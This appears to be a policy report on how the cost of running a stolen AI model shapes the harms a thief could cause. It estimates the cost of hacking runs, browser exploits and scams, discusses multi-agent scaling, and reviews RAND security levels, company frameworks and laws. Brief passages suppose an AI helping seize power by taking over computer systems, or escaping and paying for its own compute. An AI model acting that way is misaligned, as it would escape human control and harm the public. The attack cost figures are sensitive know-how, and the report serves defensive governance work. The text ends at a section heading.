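GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 intrusions and $10 million for about 60,000. An attacker would probably run out of networks worth entering, or people who could turn the access into money, long before the 60,000th intrusion.

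AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as a thief would, which makes the test a better guide to stolen models. But the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A run against an alert company would probably cost more and fail more often.

A thief's cost would also differ from $168, because it would depend on the chips used. If each run is one agent working for 15.4 hours, the earlier estimates for leading models give $23 to $123 per run on a full GB300 rack and roughly $320 to $1,600 on H200s. Even the highest figure is small compared with what a company could lose in a break-in.

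The Firefox result is different because more agents add little once one has produced a working exploit. An attacker can use that exploit against anyone running the same version of the browser, and Firefox has about 200 million users, so even a single agent may lead to an enormous number of victims.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 or more for each of six versions. A criminal could skip some of the research but would still have some setup costs, which would be the same for attacking one version or twenty.

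### Fraud and influence operations

Harm from fraud should grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies as long as there are enough people to target, but a small change in cost can determine whether a scam is profitable. Suppose a personalized scam conversation takes 20,000 tokens and one in 10,000 conversations earns $500, for an average of 5 cents each. A V4 Pro agent writing 30 tokens a second on a full GB300 rack can hold the conversation for about 2.6 cents. On H200s it costs about 34 cents, so the scam would lose money.

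The scheme would make money on the newer chips and lose it on the older ones. Near the break-even point, a fall in running cost can increase the amount of fraud by a much larger percentage. When the cost is already well below that point, it hardly matters, because fraud is limited more by the supply of bank accounts to receive the money and unblocked phone numbers. The token count and earnings are invented, so the example shows how cost affects fraud but doesn't predict how much fraud there would be.

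Influence operations have similar limits. Ten times as many agents can write ten times as many posts, but they also need accounts that platforms haven't closed, and readers' attention is limited. Cheap agents may matter more for long private conversations, where each agent talks to one person at a time, than for public posts, where one message can reach many people. If costs fall tenfold, the harm will probably grow less than tenfold, though how much less is uncertain.

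### Do copies make up for ability?

More attempts help most when a model succeeds only some of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so a second copy attacking the same network would be unnecessary. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and more copies would probably have met the same obstacles.

The browser tests also support this. Ament and colleagues spent enough on Chrome to pay for about 100 attacks on Firefox, but none of their attempts on Chrome succeeded. They warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, so the failure is better evidence of the limits of GLM-5.3 as they used it than of Chrome's safety.

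AISI's mid-2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the price of a 100-million-token attack run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4 Pro runs. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28.

V4 Pro did much worse on a long attack against The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. It ran each model only about ten times, so a model might still succeed on rare occasions over hundreds of runs. Still, V4 Pro's low price is clearly an advantage only on tasks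 it can already do.

Having many copies vote on an answer has limits too. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the first few identical agents raised accuracy, but each one after that added almost nothing. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since agents that reason alike keep supplying the same information.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number stops growing at a fixed limit, and in others it keeps growing as agents are added. Copies of one stolen model are likely to be largely redundant. A thief could add different open-weight models to the team, but this would help only if they were good enough to contribute.

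### Ten thousand agents on one problem

When agents divide up a single hard problem, the returns usually diminish because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 20 of those hours are steps that must happen in sequence. The other 80 hours can be split among any number of agents:

hours to finish = 20 + 80 ÷ number of agents

Ten agents finish in 28 hours and 100 agents in about 21. Adding more agents can't bring the time below 20 hours. If the thief pays for every agent until the job ends, going from 10 agents to 100 means paying for 2,080 agent-hours instead of 280 to save only about seven hours.

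*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates projects as networks of steps, where finishing one step opens up others. A coordinator can add an agent only when a step is ready for it, so the way the steps depend on each other limits how many agents can be useful.

Coordination also uses compute and can reduce performance. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as teams grew, while doubling the number of agents roughly quadrupled the number of tokens used. On logical reasoning, going from one agent to eight lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B by 27%. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may work together much better.

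Ord's post *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark quotes, offers a simple rule for larger teams. Making a team ten times as large gives the same benefit as letting a single agent use three to five times as many tokens. In one comparison, four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, but could finish in half the time. As a formula:

equivalent single-agent work = work per agent × (number of agents)^λ

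The exponent λ would be 1 if agents never duplicated effort. Ord's range of three to five corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7, and the four-agent comparison gives 0.5.

| Agents | Equivalent single-agent work at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he argues that extra agents help solve many problems quickly but do much less to make harder problems solvable. He reads the experiments as showing that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If so, even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Naam admits that the data are thinner than he would like.

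The best-known result from running many copies is in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for one agent. At the earlier estimates for a leading model on full GB300 racks, that much work would cost about $1.3 million to $7 million.

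If Ord's rule held for a team that large, the 10,000 agents did what one agent could have done in about one to six years. This fits Naam's view that large teams mainly make work faster. But a solution that would otherwise take years may be unavailable in practice, so the difference between speed and ability matters less as the wait gets longer.

We can't tell from this result how much the size of the team mattered, because there is no comparable attempt by 100 agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If the central idea came from outside, the agents' main achievement was carrying it out.

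Ord and Naam also measure different things. Ord compares a team with a single agent that works for longer, while Naam asks how much harder a problem the team can solve. A single agent also gets diminishing returns from working longer, so both could be right.

Teams of agents may become more efficient as models improve. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong to expect that people would need to design these teams carefully, the way they design companies. Models could learn to organize the work themselves. That should reduce duplicated effort, though it can't remove steps that have to happen in order.

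If a stolen model cost a tenth as much to run, the thief could carry out about ten times as many intrusions into separate networks, but only about three to five times as much effective work on one hard problem.

### Harms with a minimum scale

If a state steals a model, the most likely harm that requires many copies is automated AI research. A few copies can help the state's engineers, but the theft changes the balance between countries only if the state's research then outpaces that of its rivals, which have more chips and a model at least as good.

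Running more agents may not lead to many more experiments. Naam notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the tokens alone caused that increase, using ten times as many tokens would lead to about 25% more experiments. The comparison leaves out any improvement in the quality of the experiments, and a shortage of chips may have limited their number. But a thief with fewer chips than OpenAI might gain even less.

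Replacing a large workforce has a clearer minimum. An agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, so replacing a million employees would take about 240,000 agents, assuming equal speed and quality. On the earlier estimates, a tenth of China's compute could run 5,000 to 25,000 agents based on a leading closed model. A tenfold fall in cost would raise that to 50,000 to 250,000, and only the top of that range reaches the minimum. The same fall would take a criminal organization from 750 agents to 7,500, which is still far too few.

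Seizing power might also require many copies. A group trying to take over a country needs many people to run offices, watch opponents and carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. Enough obedient agents could replace some of these people, though agents alone couldn't replace soldiers. Nobody knows how many agents it would take, and a few very capable ones might be enough if they could take control of the right computer systems.

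### When fast copies matter more than many

If a defender can respond, an attack that takes too long fails no matter how many copies are running. The attacker needs

time to finish the attack < time the defender takes to respond

An attack might require 40 million tokens written one after another. In Dean's example of chips designed for inference, the same hardware could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. A slow copy would take 10.3 days to finish the attack, and a fast one about eight hours. If the targeted organizations detected intruders after 10 days, the median that Air and colleagues cite, only the 1,000 fast copies would finish in time.

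The browser tests involve a similar deadline. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and GLM-5.3 had at most two days to build each Firefox exploit. At a quarter of the speed, a two-day job would take eight days, and the next version would be out before the exploit was ready. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers ship fixes faster or keep them private until release. Either would shorten the attacker's window, with much the same effect as slowing the attacker's model.

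Using a team of agents can also speed up a task. In Ord's comparison, four agents could finish a 12-day job in six days, in time for a weekly deadline, but would use twice as many tokens. A thief trying to meet a deadline may therefore spend more on inference per task than one working through a long list of tasks.

Speed matters much less when nobody is about to respond. A spy who has gone unnoticed for a year can wait another week, and someone doing six months of laboratory work spends most of that time on tasks that a faster model can't speed up.

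### How sensitive each harm is to running cost

The evidence ratings below show how well measurements support the number of copies each harm needs and the effect of inference cost. They don't show how likely or serious each harm is.

| Harm | Copies needed | Effect of a tenfold fall in running cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a biological weapon | One, which can be slow | Almost none for anyone who can already afford the smallest suitable machine | Good on token cost, weak on help to novices |
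| Exploit for widely used software | One or a few, fast enough to beat the next update | Small | Good for Firefox in offline tests |
| Intrusions into many networks | About one per network being attacked | Up to ten times as many intrusions | Good in simulation, weak against active defenders |
| Fraud | Hundreds or thousands | About tenfold, and more near break-even | Weak, based on invented figures |
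| Influence operations | Probably thousands | Probably less than tenfold | Weak |
| Solving one very hard problem | Anywhere from one to thousands | Three to five times as much effective work | Moderate for small teams, weak for very large ones |
| Automated AI research that outpaces rivals | Probably thousands, plus chips for experiments | Little below the minimum, large near it | Weak |
| Replacing a million workers | About 240,000 | Little below the minimum, large near it | Arithmetic only |
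| Seizing power | Unknown | Unknown, possibly decisive | Theoretical |

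## Do current security levels and risk thresholds take running cost into account?

Few of the rules for protecting AI models depend on how many copies a thief could run. RAND's security levels rank attackers by their skill at stealing, companies' safety frameworks rank models by what they can do, and most laws apply to models based on the computation used to train them. Running cost appears in a few places, mainly in the companies' thresholds for automated AI research and, less visibly, in the budgets for safety tests.

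### RAND's five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. Each attacker class, which RAND calls an operational capacity category (OC1 to OC5), has all the abilities of the classes below it.

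| Level | Class of attacker | Budget for the theft, up to | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | $1,000 | – |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | $10,000 | – |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state hacking groups | $10 million | 4 |
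| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion | 8 |

Each level comes with a list of security measures. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices. At SL3 employees use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving users.

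RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on weights. The weights combine the results of expensive computation, data and research in one place, and they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to remember. As part of the first reason, RAND argues that stolen weights are easy to misuse, partly because inference costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens.

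The report also converts this price to $0.0065 per word, which must be a mistake. At the report's ratio of four tokens to three words, $0.0065 would buy about a thousand words. Anyone who used the per-word figure would overestimate a thief's costs about a thousandfold.

### Skill at stealing and compute for running the model

The budgets in the table cover only the theft. RAND lists 38 attack methods, and its experts scored how likely each class of attacker would be to carry out each one. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights. The score doesn't depend on what the attacker could do with the weights afterwards, and the report doesn't cover planning for the aftermath of a theft.

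The most capable states have both skilled hackers and many chips, so the distinction matters little for them. It matters more for OC3, which includes both disgruntled employees and crime syndicates. An employee with $10,000 could run 11 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents for 20 days on a rented H200 server. A criminal organization with $10 million a year could run about 8,200 agents all year. RAND groups the two because defending against them takes similar effort. That is sensible for planning defenses, but it doesn't measure the harm that would follow.

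States also differ in how many agents they could run. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. If it spent a tenth of the lower figure on renting GB300 racks, it could run about 560 to 3,000 agents based on a leading closed model. A tenth of China's compute could run 5,000 to 25,000 such agents. North Korea would also have much more trouble than China renting the racks.

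RAND offers the security levels as a way to estimate what a set of defenses would achieve, and leaves companies and governments to decide which level a particular model needs.

### Work toward SL5

RAND's June 2024 revision of its report only added acknowledgments, corrected the formatting and extended the appendix on attacks. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. It also recommended developing specialized hardware that would let a model serve users without exposing its weights.

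Anthropic cited that judgment when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Its announcement, *responsible scaling policy v3*, says the company might be unable to meet the higher security requirements on its own. By April, Anthropic had launched "moonshot" research projects, including a search for unconventional ways to protect models from the best-resourced attackers.

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a state's compute would be one of the few limits on what it could do with a model it was determined to steal.

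### Anthropic's framework

Several AI companies have published frameworks that specify dangerous capabilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. When a model reaches such a threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its protections.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. The table shows the security for model weights that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at each one.

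| What the model can do | Recommended weight security | Cost or attacker's resources mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Roughly RAND's SL4 | A team with millions of dollars |
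| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | No particular level | None |
| Automate AI research | Roughly RAND's SL4 | Replacing researchers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)" |

Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations if its competitors don't. For both weapons thresholds, it plans to maintain protections at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3. Since May 2025, that standard has not required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

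The last row comes closest to a test of running cost. If a researcher cost Anthropic $250 an hour (an invented figure), the model would meet the cost condition if it could do an hour of that researcher's work for $1,250 or less. An agent based on a leading model costs about $1.50 to $8 an hour on a full GB300 rack, so Anthropic could replace one researcher with 150 agents and stay under the limit. The cost condition would therefore rarely matter unless the model needed enormous amounts of reasoning.

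The condition is also about Anthropic's costs, which could be very different from a thief's. An agent costs about 13 times as much to run on an H200 as on a GB300 rack. But a state that can't recruit top AI researchers might gladly pay ten times their salaries for a model that could do their work.

Running costs also fall over time. If a model could replace the researchers only at ten times their cost, it wouldn't meet the condition, and Anthropic might protect it less strongly. At the rates estimated earlier for fixed weights, that cost would halve about every seven months to two years, so a model stolen in the meantime would eventually meet the condition.

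Anthropic's second test for automated research reduces this problem because it has no cost condition. A model also crosses the threshold if AI progress is twice as fast as before, probably because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. An expensive model that sped up Anthropic's research this much would count.

Weight security also helps keep a model from escaping. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it with sandboxes and code review among the measures for blocking harmful actions by misaligned models.

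### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs stronger security controls. Neither threshold depends on the number of copies or the cost of running them, but a model can reach Critical for self-improvement through speed, by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024.

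The OpenAI framework also discusses a model's ability to copy itself and acquire the resources to keep running. For an escaped model, this is close to the ability to pay for its own compute. But OpenAI lists it as a topic for further research, and such topics don't trigger safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND security level for each threshold: SL2 for models that greatly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that can fully automate it. The last threshold is met only if the model can replace a team of researchers at about the same total cost. A model that cost three times as much as the staff it replaced would meet Anthropic's condition but not Google DeepMind's.

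The recommendation for hacking ignores how many copies a thief could run. SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers but not crime syndicates, which belong to OC3. It would therefore probably fail to stop a criminal organization that could run thousands of agents, and the organization could break into more networks as it ran more agents.

### What the laws measure

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Unlike Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated AI research, these laws do not directly use running cost. They mostly use training compute and company size to determine which models or developers to regulate.

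The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess the risks and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers set a security goal by naming the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, much as RAND does.

The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. One criterion it can consider is the number of parameters, which roughly indicates how much hardware the model needs. But the law treats more parameters as a sign of greater risk, even though a thief could run fewer copies of a larger model on the same chips.

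California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. The law lets developers decide how strong that protection should be.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biological attack could meet that definition. Thousands of copies of a stolen model, each defrauding different people, probably wouldn't, even if the losses added up to several billion dollars. The definition leaves out some of the harms that depend most on running cost.

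New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, New York's law will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The revenue tests measure whether a developer can afford compliance and don't account for how much a thief could spend on chips to run a stolen model.

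The details of these laws could still change. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Why training compute misses running cost

Two approximate formulas show how models with similar training compute can cost very different amounts to run:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

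operations to run the model ≈ 2 × weights used per token × number of tokens processed

Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training takes about four more, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. The table compares two invented models and leaves out reinforcement learning.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 50 billion | 500 billion |
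| Training tokens | 200 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Training operations | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations to run one token | 100 billion | 1 trillion |

Model B is above California's threshold and Model A is below it, although a thief with the same computing power could process ten times as many tokens with Model A. How many more agents the thief could run would also depend on memory and the links between chips. A threshold on training compute can therefore miss a model that is cheap to run in large numbers and cover one that few thieves could run at scale. Quantization and better serving software make training compute an even poorer guide to running cost, because they can lower that cost after the training total is fixed.

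Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover both models but still treat them alike. Another weakness of these thresholds, which Ord raises, is that longer reasoning can make a model more capable without more training.

The 10²⁶ threshold also excludes some of the most capable models. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic said an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was also below the threshold and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

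Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

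David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. He puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan knows Anthropic's figures, so his account is better evidence about Claude, but he said "most" models, and other companies may use much more. Neither side's argument is about the cost of running a model.

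The same gap would remain if companies used pretraining loss in place of training compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on loss. But a much smaller model can reach the same loss as a large one if it is trained on more data, and it would be cheaper to run.

### The budget hidden in a safety test

Every capability test limits the tokens, hours or attempts a model can use. If the model fails within that limit, the developer may conclude that it lacks the capability, even though it might succeed if a thief let it run for longer.

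If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, a test with ten attempts has an 18% chance of producing at least one success, while a thief who can afford 200 attempts has a 98% chance.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting better results from a model, such as making many attempts and keeping the best. It considered the risk of substantially underestimating its models low. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for tests that use the model's most powerful settings and approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. The EU's code of practice similarly asks developers to match the abilities of likely misusers. Tests that follow these requirements can account for an attacker's compute, but only if the testers decide how much an attacker could spend.

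Token limits also hide differences in cost between models. UK AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same number of tokens for each attack run, although one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4 Pro runs. Setting the same spending limit for both models would have come closer to testing what a criminal could do.

A test can also overstate risk, because a capability that appears only after $100,000 of computation may count toward a threshold in the same way as one that costs $1, although far fewer people could use it. Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons mostly avoid this problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without access to a model. A novice needs only one copy of the model, so the cost of running thousands of copies doesn't affect the result.

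### Reasons to leave running cost out

A developer can't recall stolen weights, so its security has to be good enough for whatever the thief can do with them later. At the rates estimated for fixed weights, running cost would fall about 3- to 43-fold in three years. A thief who could afford to run 100 agents at first could then afford 270 to 4,300. A rule based on the cost at release would not account for that growth. But if open-weight models catch up with the stolen model within six or seven months, the stolen weights would add little risk by the time running them became much cheaper.

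Running cost also hardly matters when one copy is enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says he worries most about someone using a model "to do something terrible". The release of a better model a few months later wouldn't reassure him, because the thief could still use the old one. A commenter on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that models do today's tasks so cheaply that, if any of those tasks were catastrophically risky, the amount of inference compute would hardly matter.

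Running cost is also harder to regulate than training compute. A training run has one compute total, which the developer can record before release. The cost of an agent-hour depends on the chips, the speed and how many sessions share them, and it can change the following month. If a higher running cost meant weaker security requirements, developers would also have a reason to overstate it. Regulators can't easily check even training compute, since AI companies usually keep it secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively.

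A simple rule also makes it easier to see when a company has broken its word. The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that the policies could work without ironclad commitments because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. If the standard changed with every new estimate of running cost, a company could more easily argue that it had complied.

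These reasons are strongest for weapons advice, where one copy may be enough. They are weaker for automated AI research, which takes many agents working for months. A model that replaces a researcher for $100 an hour could change the balance of power between countries, while one that does so for $100,000 an hour might be little more than a demonstration. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include cost conditions in their thresholds for automating AI research.

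## How could running cost be built into thresholds and security levels?

Developers and regulators could consider running cost for harms beyond automated AI research, and could count what a thief would pay instead of what the developer pays. They could do this in at least four ways. The table separates what researchers have already published from what is worked out here.

| Option | Already in print | New here |
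|---|---|---|
| Report how many agents fixed budgets would sustain | Counts of the agents a developer could run | The same count for a thief, as a routine disclosure |
| Set the security level by how many agents likely thieves could run | Levels that vary with the type of harm, and thresholds based on expected harm | The calculation that leads from a thief's budget to a level |
| Test models at the budget an attacker will have later | Tests at several budgets, or at the attacker's means | Raising the budget in line with the expected fall in cost |
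| Review security when costs fall or open-weight models catch up | General advice to track how dangerous capabilities spread | Specific marks, including for relaxing protection |

### Report how many agents a budget would sustain

For every model near a capability threshold, the developer would report how many concurrent agents a thief could run on a few standard yearly budgets. Researchers already estimate how many copies developers could run. Ord calls the number of copies "a key parameter for AI governance", because it affects how much a model can change the world on the day it is ready. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides the tokens OpenAI's models process each day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing, and arrives at about 7 million digital workers for tasks the models can already do. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027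 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute.

At the rents and serving rates used earlier, a report for a thief might look like this:

| Yearly budget | V4 Pro on H200s | V4 Pro on GB300s | Leading closed model on GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.1–0.7 |
| $1 million | 61 | 820 | 14–75 |
| $1 billion | 61,000 | 820,000 | 14,000–75,000 |

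Nobody can rent a small fraction of a server for a year, so agent-hours are a better unit for small budgets. On a full GB300 rack, $10,000 buys about 72,000 agent-hours of V4 Pro or 1,300 to 6,500 agent-hours of a leading closed model. The developer should also name the smallest machine that can hold the model, since that sets the price of running a single copy.

The counts of copies are comparable only if every developer assumes the same chips, speed and length of text. In Dean's example of inference chips, the same hardware could run 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones, so a developer could report a count hundreds of times lower by assuming a high speed. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index could help convert results from one chip to another.

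Competitors can also learn something about the model's size from a count. Developers could publish the count in wide bands, such as 10 to 100 agents, and give the exact figure only to a regulator. Reporting a count would be the easiest of the four options to adopt, but somebody would still have to decide how many agents are too many.

### Set the security level by what likely thieves could run

Google DeepMind already recommends different security levels for different kinds of harm, for reasons quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). For harmful manipulation it recommends only SL2, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. For hacking, it argues that automated cyber-defense and social adaptation make higher levels unnecessary, and that these levels would hamper innovation.

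A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offers a place to put the number of copies a thief could run:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

They use it to compare ways of releasing a model, such as open weights or access through the developer's servers. For theft, the number of attacks could come from the thief's budget:

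number of attacks = concurrent agents × attacks per agent

A regulator could estimate how much harm each of RAND's classes of attacker could cause with the number of agents it can afford to run, then require a security level that stops every class able to cause more than an agreed amount. This method suits only harms that grow with the number of agents.

Estimates of thieves' budgets could start from what attackers have spent in the past. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts attackers into five financial tiers, from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the Conti ransomware group's campaigns fall between $1 million and $10 million. These sums cover whole operations, so a group that spends the same amount and also has to pay people would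 have less to spend on compute. But a group that expects a stolen model to earn money might spend more than it has before.

### Test at the budget an attacker will have later

The token limit in a safety test could reflect how many tokens a thief will be able to afford while the model is still useful:

tokens to allow = attacker's spending per attempt × tokens per dollar today × expected fall in cost

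UK AISI reported that a 100-million-token attack run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $85. If running the same weights becomes 2 to 12 times cheaper over two years, an attacker will be able to buy 200 million to 1.2 billion tokens per attempt for the same money. To test at that level now, the developer has to pay today's price, up to about $1,000 a run. That is expensive for a single test but very little compared with the cost of training the model.

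Models do much better on hacking tests with larger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take humans about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, and 74.4% without it. Removing the limit raised its score on defensive tasks only from 91.3% to 93.9%, but there was little room for improvement.

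More tokens don't always improve results. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether results have stopped rising. If they have, there is no need to test at a future thief's larger budget.

The security company Irregular proposes cost per success as another guide, as described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls at first as the budget per attempt grows, then rises once the extra tokens go to attempts that have already failed. A thief trying to save money would choose a budget per attempt near the point where cost per success is lowest.

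Anterola and colleagues warn that a threshold that states no compute budget is "implicitly permissive at higher compute". Their lowest hacking threshold therefore sets a budget of 100 million tokens per run. A model in effect crosses this threshold by completing The Last Ones once in an agreed number of runs. Fixing the number of tokens makes companies' results comparable, but the limit becomes less realistic as tokens get cheaper. A dollar limit, reconverted to tokens each year, would avoid this.

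Zhang has proposed matching tests to an attacker's means, and Ord suggests capability tests that assume large inference budgets. AISI notes that more people will be able to afford high budgets as token costs fall. This report adds the step of multiplying today's budget by a forecast of that fall.

### Review security when costs or open-weight models pass a mark

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper computation. Under the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, everyone gets better performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. The paper recommends that governments require leading developers to assess how dangerous capabilities will spread. It analyzes the cost of training, but cheaper inference has the same access effect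 on anyone who already holds the weights.

To turn this advice into a rule, a regulator could require a review whenever the cost of an agent-hour halves, or when an open-weight model matches the protected model on tests for the harm in question. Raising protection only after costs have fallen would be too late for weights already stolen. It may also take too long, because security against the most capable states could take many years to build (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

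The review therefore has to look ahead at least as long as the next security level takes to build. If that is two years and running cost falls 3.5-fold a year, the developer should start building it when the number of agents a thief could afford to run reaches a twelfth of the limit.

Relaxing protection should be harder than raising it. Before a developer relaxes protection of an old closed model, an open-weight model would need to match it on long tasks as well as short tests, and cost no more to run. The developer would also have to show that the old weights have no other value to a thief, such as revealing methods the developer still uses in newer models. If all of this holds, strict protection of the old model mostly adds expense, and the developer could spend the money on protecting its latest model.

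### A worked case: break-ins by a criminal organization

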